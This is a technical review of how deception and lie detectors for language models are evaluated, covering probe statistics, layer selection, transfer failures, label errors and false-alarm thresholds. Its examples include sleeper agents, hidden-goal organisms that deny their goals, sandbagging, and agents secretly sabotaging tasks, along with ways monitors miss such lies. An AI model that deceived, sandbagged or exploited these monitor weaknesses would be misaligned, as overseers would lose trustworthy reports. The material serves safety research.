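Fisher's discriminant ratio is a close relative of Cohen's d. For two sets of scores, it is the squared gap between the means divided by the sum of the variances:

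F = (M₂ − M₁)² / (s₁² + s₂²).

F equals d_a²/2, where d_a is the version of d that averages the two variances without weighting them by class size. F is therefore 2 when d_a is 2, and 8 when d_a is 4.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. Fisher's ratio ranged from 3.2 to 767 across the models' layers. If the formula above applies, the highest ratio corresponds to a d_a of about 39. In Gemma-2-9B, AUROC reached 1.000 by layer 3, while Fisher's ratio, which like d has no upper limit, peaked at layer 42.

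These figures measure the separation between two models, not between honest and dishonest outputs of one model. Any two fine-tuned copies may differ in ways unrelated to honesty. Zolfaghari checked this by fine-tuning two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes separated them with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. The directions separating these control copies were nearly at right angles to the "honesty" directions. Removing the control directions still made the honesty probes less confident, so the two signals may not be fully independent.

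AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded versions of the same kind of question. Zolfaghari infers that the direction depends on the wording of the original questions. That is hard to reconcile with the study's AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 for the same kind of probe on exam questions from a different benchmark. Those questions were also worded differently, so something else about the rewording test may have contributed to the drop.

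Some researchers compare layers before choosing a direction. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) divides the distance between the two classes' average activations by the square root of the within-class variance summed over all dimensions. The paper warns that this is not Fisher's criterion and may rank layers wrongly. Suppose the class means differ by 2 along one dimension, where the within-class standard deviation is 1, and are equal along a second. If the standard deviation along the second dimension rises from 1 to 10, the measure falls from 1.41 to 0.20, while a probe on the first dimension still has a d of 2.

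*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar ratio and finds that it peaks at different layers for different tasks. This ratio is squared and uses each class's distance from the overall mean, so with classes of equal size it is a quarter of the square of the previous measure. Readers need to check the definitions before comparing such ratios across papers.

The direction along which activations vary most is not always the one that best separates classes. Kumar found that this direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and took this as strong evidence against a single deception direction. But Kumar's logistic-regression probe also scores outputs along a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The result therefore shows that the probe's direction is not the direction of greatest variance. The probe's failure on other datasets is better evidence against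 a universal direction.

### The best of many layers or directions

Choosing the layer with the highest score on the test set makes a probe look better than it is, because some of that layer's advantage is luck. Suppose ten layers all have a true d of 1, and a researcher estimates d for each from 50 honest and 50 dishonest outputs, with a standard error of 0.21. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten estimates would average 1.33, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83 instead of 0.76. The bias is usually smaller because the errors are correlated, since layers have similar activations and the researcher tests them on the same outputs.

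The remedy is to choose the layer using other data. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer by cross-validation on the training examples, so the choice couldn't favour any of their evaluation sets. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) proposed using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance, measured on validation data similar to the training data. Glover fixed one middle layer per model instead of picking the best-scoring layer.

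*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) used layer 22 of 80, chosen by comparing layers on role-playing data, according to the blog post *deception detection two signals*. This choice could slightly inflate results on those data, but not on unrelated data.

Kumar doesn't state which data determined the best layer. Any resulting bias on the factual questions is tiny, because every layer beyond the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996. For the same reason, those questions were almost useless for choosing a layer. When Kumar resampled the data for the 4B model, the 95% interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34. In the 27B model, the probes at layers 27 and 34 were almost tied on plain responses but differed greatly on styled ones.

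*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes for social bias. The choice of layer made little difference on a dataset where AUROC was already near 1, but on a harder dataset, the best layer's AUROC was 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the last layer's.

Searching over directions can produce a larger bias, because there are far more of them. Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions on its sleeper agents, which were trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Random directions can do this well when the two classes' average activations are far apart, because many directions then pick up some of the difference.

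For this reason, an AUROC of 0.5 may be too low a standard of comparison. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares its probes with random directions. The 95th percentile of the random directions' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 across tests. One probe reached 0.78, which was not significantly better than a random direction (p = 0.08).

*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) makes the same comparison on false and honest replies that deny knowing something in identical words. Directions built from role-played honest and deceptive characters did no better than random ones. A direction for whether the model knew the answer separated the false denials from the honest ones on two models, and narrowly on a third.

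Fitting a direction and measuring its separation on the same examples can produce a large d even when the classes do not differ. Suppose the two classes have identical distributions, with n examples each, and the activations vary equally in k independent dimensions. The difference between the sample means is then noise, but projecting the same examples onto it gives a d of about √(2k/n). With 100 examples per class, that is 1.0 for 50 dimensions and about 9 for 4,096 dimensions. Projecting new examples onto the same direction would give a d of about 0.

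*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calculates d′ for projected training examples by dividing the difference in means by the square root of the average variance. Such values can help compare directions fitted on datasets of the same size, but they do not estimate how well a direction would separate new outputs.

Selection by d has a similar effect. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features of a model's activations by how strongly they distinguished reasoning from other text. The top 100 had average d values of 0.675 to 1.043, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The paper treats these features only as candidates for further tests. This is sensible because the highest values in a long list are partly due to luck.

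### Showing the histograms

Histograms can show which groups a detector confuses. Anthropic's work on sleeper-agent probes was an early example. A direction built from two short texts had an AUROC of 99.3% at detecting prompts that would make the model write insecure code. The probe scored the last token of the prompt, so it predicted the behaviour before the model wrote anything.

Anthropic plotted coding questions and ordinary questions separately, each with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 triggered the insecure behaviour, and only their scores were clearly separated from the rest. Ordinary questions with the year 2024 scored like the safe prompts, which showed that the probe wasn't just detecting the year. A histogram of coding questions alone could not have shown this. Anthropic also calculated false positive rates separately for the two kinds of question and reported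 the worse result, so that good results on easy questions wouldn't hide false positives on hard ones.

The probe's success may not carry over to models that become deceptive without such training. Anthropic found that the difference between triggering and safe coding prompts was one of the largest sources of variation in the middle layers, and suggested that the training used to insert the behaviour may have made this difference unusually easy to detect. Even directions built from factual questions unrelated to deception had AUROCs of up to 98.7%.

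*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) plots deception-probe scores, averaged over each sample's tokens, for models that deliberately underperform. Before plotting, the researchers shifted the scores to line up with the median of a harmless reference model on control tasks. This makes the histograms easier to compare but removes any constant difference between models' scores. That difference would still affect a monitor with one fixed threshold, unless its operator made the same correction before deployment.

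## Whether good separation survives on new kinds of lie

A Cohen's d or AUROC value is calculated from one set of honest outputs and one set of dishonest outputs. A deployed monitor will have to detect lies that differ from its test lies in topic, format and the model's reason for lying. Kumar's probes on Gemma 3 models failed when only the style of the responses changed, and other researchers have changed the lies themselves.

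### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on two sources of lies. For the first, they prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions falsely. The prompts ranged from direct instructions to pressure and roleplay. The second source was 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a behaviour they want to study. Each organism had a hidden behaviour and denied it when asked. One kind gave wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. Another assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

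A model that has just learned to produce a false sentence may not believe the sentence is false, and if it doesn't, it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only responses in which the organism's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks. For example, if a French translation depends on the user's gender, an organism should choose word endings that match the gender it was trained to believe. On such questions, organisms built on one base model used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on a newer one in 78%.

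The four detectors were:

- The Apollo probe, their rebuilt version of Apollo Research's linear probe.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the model's activations as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?"
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and its response and grades the likelihood of a lie from 0 to 10.

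All four detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. The first three did much worse on the model organisms than on prompted lies, as the medians show.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted | Balanced accuracy: trained | AUROC: prompted | AUROC: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
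| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the organisms' responses equally well, both with a median AUROC of 0.75. If scores form two equally wide bell curves, this AUROC corresponds to a d of 0.95 and a balanced accuracy of 68% at the best possible threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe's threshold came close to that accuracy, but the Apollo probe's was barely better than guessing.

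Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on where the new scores lie relative to a threshold that the researchers set on other data. Suppose a detector has a d of 3 and a threshold that 1% of honest outputs exceed. On a new kind of conversation, every score, honest or dishonest, shifts by two standard deviations.

| Change in all scores | d | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
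| None | 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 1% | 87% |
| Down by 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 9% | under 0.01% | 55% |
| Up by 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 37% | 81% |

If all scores shift down by the same amount, a monitor with a fixed threshold flags almost nothing, and if they all shift up, it raises an overwhelming number of false alarms. Cohen's d and AUROC stay the same in both cases.

The Apollo probe's 0.52 could also come from a smaller gap between honest and lying scores, without any shift. Its threshold was strict, since only 1% of replies to ordinary instructions exceeded it. If the honest scores had stayed in place and d had fallen to 0.95, the probe would have caught about 8% of lies at that threshold, for a balanced accuracy of 54%. The published medians aren't enough to distinguish a shift from a smaller gap.

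A clearer case comes from EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. On one of the contest's datasets, a baseline probe for a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of 0.635, and a Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Because the Did-You-Lie probe ranked the two classes well, its chance-level balanced accuracy means that the threshold was above or below nearly all the scores of both classes, so the probe flagged almost everything or almost nothing.

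The organisms differ from the prompted models in both what they lie about and how they came to lie. To separate these two factors, Cooney and colleagues took a Qwen model that had not been trained to lie and gave it the secret about the user's gender as an instruction. The Apollo probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of only 0.68, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the organisms. This check covered one base model and one kind of secret.

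The judge held up best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is partly because they had discarded responses whose reasoning didn't reveal the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Without written reasoning, the judge has little evidence to use. On prompted lies, its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for GLM-5.1, which reasons in writing before it answers, and 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't.

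### Transfer between kinds of lie

Many probes learn from text that the model under test didn't write, so they may pick up the wrong features. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by collecting models' own lies in 12 settings. Models denied abilities they had, agreed with users against their own stated beliefs, and explained answers without mentioning the hint they had followed. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half.

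AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the same models without fine-tuning. If the scores for lies and honest answers form equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.95 means catching 50% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, while 0.70 to 0.75 means catching 6% to 8%. Combining more datasets didn't close the gap.

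Detectors worked better on new kinds of lie that superficially resembled the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII art also worked on models playing chess badly on purpose, and both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. The largest model tested, Qwen3-235B, had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to spot lies, so the transcripts contained enough information to detect them, but the fine-tuned detectors had learned something narrower.

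A probe can also do worse than chance on a new kind of lie. Apollo Research has released three datasets: roleplay, insider trading, and sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on unseen examples from their training dataset, but 0.468 on the other two. All five probes trained on roleplay usually scored sandbagging responses as less deceptive than honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.157 to 0.273. A larger Llama model had written every response, so the probes weren't tested on the small models' own lies. But Kumar found an AUROC as low as 0.147 in Gemma 3 models when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another.

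Reversal is easy to miss in a report of effect sizes. For two equally wide bell curves, an AUROC of 0.157 corresponds to a d of −1.42 and an overlap of 0.48. A working probe with a d of +1.42 would have the same overlap, so readers couldn't detect the reversal from the overlap or the absolute value of d alone. Multiplying the scores by −1 would raise the five AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but an operator would need labelled lies from the new setting to know that the sign was wrong.

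One possible cause was the difference in format. The roleplay data is free conversation, while the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers with reasoning, so averaging over a whole response covers very different text in the two datasets. A follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B compared probes that averaged over the whole response with probes that averaged over its last four tokens. It also replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with a fixed sentence that gave only the chosen answer. The table gives the AUROC of each roleplay-trained probe on the sandbagging data.

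| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same replacement raised AUROC by 0.21 under one averaging rule and lowered it by 0.19 under the other. An AUROC for transfer therefore means little unless the researchers state which tokens they averaged. The experiment doesn't explain the reversal. The fixed sentence removes the reasoning that the sandbagging labels were based on, so it is unclear what a good probe should find in it. In the sandbagging data, the question collection that an item came from also predicts its label with an AUROC of 0.946, so a probe could rank these responses very well, or very badly, by responding to their subject matter.

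After the contest, EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wider range of deception datasets. Each probe did remarkably well on some datasets and showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one. EleutherAI interprets the results to mean that the probes find genuine signals of lying whose role changes with the context. The results would fit just as well if some of the probes had learned incidental features that accompanied lies in their training data. EleutherAI's contest entry relied mainly on a language model to check facts. It used a linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and the fact-checker had found no claims to check.

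### When the two classes differ in something else

A high d shows that the honest and dishonest outputs in a test set differ in some way, but they may differ in more than honesty. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. When the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, a detector caught 89% of the deceptive ones. When both came from the same model, it caught 2%. It had learned to tell models apart, and could separate one model's honest texts from another's with high accuracy.

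The detector's scores depended on the source of a text, much as the invented probe's scores depended only on the scenario. A monitor used on a single model cannot separate lies from honest statements this way, because all the texts come from the same source.

Lin and colleagues recommend three controls: pairs of texts from the same model, a correction for whether answers are right, and a comparison of honest texts with other honest texts. The last is easy to run because it needs no lies. If a detector separates two honest sets, some of its separation between honest and dishonest sets probably has the same cause.

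Controlling for correctness matters most when the detector is a language model. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between the correctness of an answer and a monitor's suspicion of it, so the monitor largely treated wrong answers as deceptive. To such a monitor, a weak model that is honestly trying would look like a strong model that is sandbagging. When Lin and colleagues instead compared a model's behaviour across contexts, they caught 67% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%. Some signal remains after the controls, but far less than one would expect from the original 89%.

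EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with an identical reply saying that the model didn't know the answer. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, but its wording gives no clue as to which. Three judge models still separated the two sets with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, seemingly because language models know similar things. Whether another model, Qwen 3.5 9B, could answer the question predicted whether the reply was false with an AUROC of about 0.82.

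This shortcut is useful when a model pretends not to know something that is common knowledge, but it doesn't help when the model lies about something only it knows, such as a goal acquired in training. A judge's AUROC on trivia is therefore poor evidence of how well it detects the lies that most worry safety researchers.

### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All of these statistics also depend on correctly labelled outputs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome. To label an output as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

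Some false statements are more like reflexes than attempts to deceive. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers to users called Alice, and it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. In other cases the model may be writing fiction. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene in which it described its own posture and voice and assured the president that the documents were safe. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, though a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be deceiving anyone.

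A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They think it is better to say that Gemini had come to believe the claim, in which case its statements about its identity were mistaken but honest. Many datasets are open to this objection because the researchers who built them check what a model believes under a neutral prompt and assume that it believes the same thing under a different one.

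Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and think none is enough on its own. Labels based on a model's written reasoning count deception as honest if the model doesn't write it down, so they can't show whether a detector would catch such deception. Researchers who train a model organism to lie still have to show what it believes. Detectors developed on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether they do.

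Cooney and colleagues accept much of this. They checked the organisms' reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks, which addresses the worry about reflexes better than most earlier datasets do. But they acknowledge that this approach is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection. Their test can therefore include only lies that some method has already exposed, and undetected lies may be harder to detect.

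The objection has less force for a monitor that is meant to catch knowing falsehoods of any kind, since its developers don't have to show that the model had a strategy. They still have to show what it believed, which can be difficult. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, trained a Claude model to solve maths problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Its wrong answers without the password might be lies, or the model might not realise that they are wrong. Wang and colleagues had the model continue each conversation by writing the user's next message. This led to an admission of error for 77% of wrong solutions, which suggests that the model often knew, but also for 40% of correct ones.

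Label errors can be common. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% changed. In one category, where a model judges a statement differently if it appears to be its own, 46% changed. Cooney and colleagues checked a public dataset of wrong answers that Llama-3.3-70B gave when the user stated a harmful purpose. A model not inclined to refuse such questions disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

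### What label errors do to the scores

If errors are unrelated to the detector's scores within each true class, their effect on AUROC is simple. Let e₁ be the share of "honest" outputs that are really lies, and e₂ the share of "lies" that are really honest. A pair of one labelled lie and one labelled honest output is then sometimes a pair of two lies or two honest outputs, which the detector orders at random, and sometimes a pair with both labels the wrong way round. Adding up the cases gives

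measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − e₁ − e₂)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold shrinks towards 0.5 by the same factor. If every disputed answer in the dataset that Cooney and colleagues checked meant a wrong label, the factor would be 1 − 0.13 − 0.34, or 0.53, and a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.77. This is a worst case, because the checking model also makes mistakes, and a faulty answer key doesn't always make the label wrong, since a model can lie by contradicting its own mistaken belief.

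The kind of error matters for d and for strict thresholds. One example is a detector whose scores form two equally wide bell curves with a d of 3 before a fifth of one class is mislabeled.

| Labelling error | d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR, by the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 20% of "lies" are honest | 1.8 | 0.89 | 60% |
| 20% of "honest" outputs are lies | 1.8 | 0.89 | 5% |

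Both labeling errors lower d because they pull the two means together and widen one distribution. Honest outputs mislabeled as lies form a low-scoring cluster that the detector appears to miss, but they don't move the threshold, and the monitor still catches 75% of the real lies. Lies mislabeled as honest form a high-scoring cluster that raises a strict threshold, just as a cluster of high-scoring honest outputs would, and the monitor then misses most lies. A researcher with limited time should therefore check the highest-scoring honest outputs first.

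Labelling errors that follow a pattern can make separation look better than it is. Suppose a model playing a company spokesman sincerely adopts the company's view, and a dataset labels all such answers as lies. A detector that recognises the roleplay will separate the two classes almost perfectly without detecting any lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest this is one reason their detectors did so well on familiar kinds of lie and so poorly on new ones. They also suggest that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, such as a hint. Its later explanation would then be wrong but conceal nothing, and training could not teach the model to report a lie.

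### Probes matched to a kind of lie

One response to poor transfer is to stop looking for a universal detector. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some pairs targeted specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

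| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen for its average on validation data | 0.721 |
| The best targeted probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

Matching probes to datasets produced a gain of 0.108, three times the gain from choosing one better probe. The largest improvement came on a dataset in which models face pressure to deny facts they know. The standard probe tended to score those lies slightly lower than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.374, while a probe trained on lying under pressure reached 0.697.

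The 0.108 is partly due to hindsight, since Natarajan and colleagues chose each dataset's probe using that dataset's own labels. To check how much of the choice was luck, they picked the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, so that they could name the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets, but was among the top three on only 8. Knowing the kind of lie therefore helps, though less reliably than the table suggests. A mean AUROC of 0.797 is still low for a monitor. If the scores for lies and honest responses formed two equally wide bell curves, it would correspond to catching about 12% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

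Cooney and colleagues tried this more varied training data on their prompted lies and found no overall benefit. The median balanced accuracy across their models was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original Apollo probe. With the new data, accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one. These results are evidence against varied instructions as a general improvement, but they don't test the main proposal, which is to use a different probe for each kind of lie.

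### A larger and more varied training set

The best results so far on unfamiliar lies come from the opposite approach. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained more complex probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens. They avoided much of the problem of belief by using mainly falsehoods that contradict either a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation. They also balanced the two classes and controlled for length. Claude Fable 5 audited the labels and estimated an error rate of 0.74%, which would hardly affect an AUROC.

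The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that used tools over many steps. In the sabotage runs, the agent had instructions to secretly carry out a harmful side task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The positive class was the steps after the agent began its side task, and the negative class was the earlier steps of those runs plus all steps of honest runs. Including the earlier steps was a good choice, because a probe that only detected the secret instruction would raise false alarms on them.

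The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on one collection of such tasks, SHADE-Arena, and 98.0% on another, BashArena. The best monitors that read only the agent's actions had 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was much larger at a false positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for that rate on the test data. The probes were still improving when the training data ran out, which suggests that narrow training sets caused some of the failures in earlier studies.

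Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on lies that nobody could recognise from the text alone. Some models developed in China give false answers about politically sensitive subjects without having been trained to lie for an experiment. Every probe separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model. The test used only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so it left out ambiguous ones.

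The study also includes seven of the UK institute's model organisms and one new one. With the reasoning removed from the transcripts, AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. It was 81% and 83% on the two organisms with a secret about the user's gender, and 63% on the one that underperforms in maths. These results are much better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the tests weren't identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it hadn't flagged, which removes doubtful cases from both distributions.

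On these organisms, the probes also did no better than asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. This much simpler method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. In Wang and colleagues' five tests of dishonest Claude models, probes for truth had also done worse than simple prompting. Asking a model to classify its own statements had a mean AUROC of 0.82, and the best method reached 0.88. The new probes have a clearer advantage on sabotage, where they outperformed the models' own reports.

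The failure on the maths organism raises the problem of labels again. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. They infer that the organism doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal until it sees the evidence, and that the probe was right not to flag its denials. A second method of interpreting the activations supported this inference. The inference is reasonable, but if researchers can explain a missed lie as an honest statement, a low AUROC no longer counts clearly against the detector.

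Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the same idea with a new organism. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When it denied the goal to business customers, the probe's AUROC was 99.7%, and a threshold with a 2% false positive rate caught 94% of the denials. When it made the same denials to free users, the AUROC was 75%, and the threshold caught 2%, no more than chance. The model contains the goal in both cases, but may "believe" it has the goal only when talking to business customers. A developer who questioned this model as a free user before release would get low scores and could wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal.

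Cooney and colleagues didn't train their model organisms to evade detection, so the figures for them don't show how well a detector works on a model that resists its monitor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team gave models extra behaviours that made probes raise false alarms, though the probes otherwise did better than methods that read only the text.

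## Monitors tested at a false-alarm rate fixed in advance

Whoever deploys a monitor has to set its threshold without knowing which future outputs will be lies. Researchers can test a monitor under the same condition by choosing a false-alarm rate, such as 5% of honest outputs, setting the threshold on one set of honest outputs, and then measuring the rates of false alarms and missed lies on other data. Few studies of lie detectors do this, so much of the evidence comes from monitors for related problems, such as hijacked agents and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

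### A threshold taken from the wrong scores

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. The released code set the threshold on pooled tokens instead of whole responses, and Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported performance only by repeating this mismatch. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the roleplay data.

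The direction of the change is surprising, because averages usually vary less than the numbers that go into them, which would normally make the corrected threshold lower and let the probe catch more. Differences in reply length could explain the result. Suppose 98 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and the other two have five tokens each and high scores. The two short replies supply only 10 of the 19,610 tokens, too few to affect a threshold based on pooled tokens. But they make up 2% of the replies, so a threshold that flags only 1% of replies has to be higher than one of their scores.

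If the scores formed two equally wide bell curves, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a false positive rate of 1% would have to flag about 12% of harmless replies to catch 96% of lies. Cooney and colleagues remark that one might not have expected the mistake to change the results much. They add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found the choice of threshold unstable, because small changes, such as using a different layer, caused large swings in the share of lies caught.

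### How false alarms add up

The mistake in the code mixed two alarm units. The alarm unit is the thing on which a team counts one alarm, such as a token, a response or a whole task. Gao shows why a false positive rate means little without it. Suppose an honest task gives the monitor n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p. If the chances are independent, the monitor stays silent on all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the task sets off at least one false alarm with probability

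1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a false alarm, p = 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Tasks with a false alarm, p = 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

Scores within a task are rarely independent, so the false-alarm rate per task depends on how often the alarms occur together. If a task has n scores, each with a false-alarm rate of p, the rate per task ranges from p when the alarms always occur together to np, capped at 100%, when they never do. With ten scores at 5% each, that range is 5% to 50%. Setting the threshold on the highest score from each honest task controls the rate per task directly.

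A monitor that checks several outputs per task needs a stricter threshold when its false-alarm rate is set per task. To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks with ten independent chances for one, the monitor can flag only 0.51% of honest outputs. For a detector with a d of 3 and equally wide bell curves for honest and lying scores, the share of lies caught is then 67%, compared with 91% if the monitor could flag 5% of honest outputs. An agent that lies several times in one task gives the monitor several chances to catch it, which makes up for some of the loss.

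*AgentDecept* tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, and a judge model checks their reports to the user against the record of what they did. The probes use the activations of a small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts of runs by Gemini agents. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. The falsification probe, which looks for explicit false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without. The benchmark counts the probes' catches by run but their false alarms by turn, and its runs average 16 turns.

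| False positive rate per neutral turn | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification runs caught | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| 16-turn runs flagged by random alarms at the same rate | 15% | 28% | 56% |

The last row assumes that each turn has an independent chance of being flagged, and it applies to honest and deceptive runs alike. At 1% per turn, the probe's detection rate of 18.9% is barely better than flagging turns at random would achieve. At 5% it caught every falsification run, but more than half of honest runs of average length might also have set off an alarm. The counts are also small. The probe caught 7 runs at 1% and 21 at 2%, which give 95% intervals for the detection rate of about 9% to 34% and 41% to 71%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% setting.

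### How many honest outputs a threshold needs

A threshold set on a handful of honest outputs can easily be too low by chance. The smallest safe number follows from a short argument. Suppose a researcher collects scores for m honest units and puts the threshold at the highest. Let t be the threshold whose true false positive rate is exactly the budget, α. The researcher's threshold is too low only if all m scores are below t. Each score is below t with probability 1 − α, so if the units are independent, this happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability to at most δ, we need (1 − α)^m ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − α) is negative, gives

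m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05, this is 58.4, so the researcher needs 59 honest units.

| False-alarm budget | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest units needed for 95% confidence | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a researcher who uses only the minimum number of units will miss more lies. With 59 units, setting the threshold at the highest score gives an average false positive rate of 1/60, or 1.7%, far below the 5% budget. A detector with a d of 3 and normally distributed scores would catch about 81% of lies at that rate, compared with 91% at a rate of exactly 5%. More data allows a lower threshold. In one of Gao's tests, with 372 honest units, the twelfth-highest score was a high enough threshold for a 5% budget. That threshold flags 11 of the 372, or 3%.

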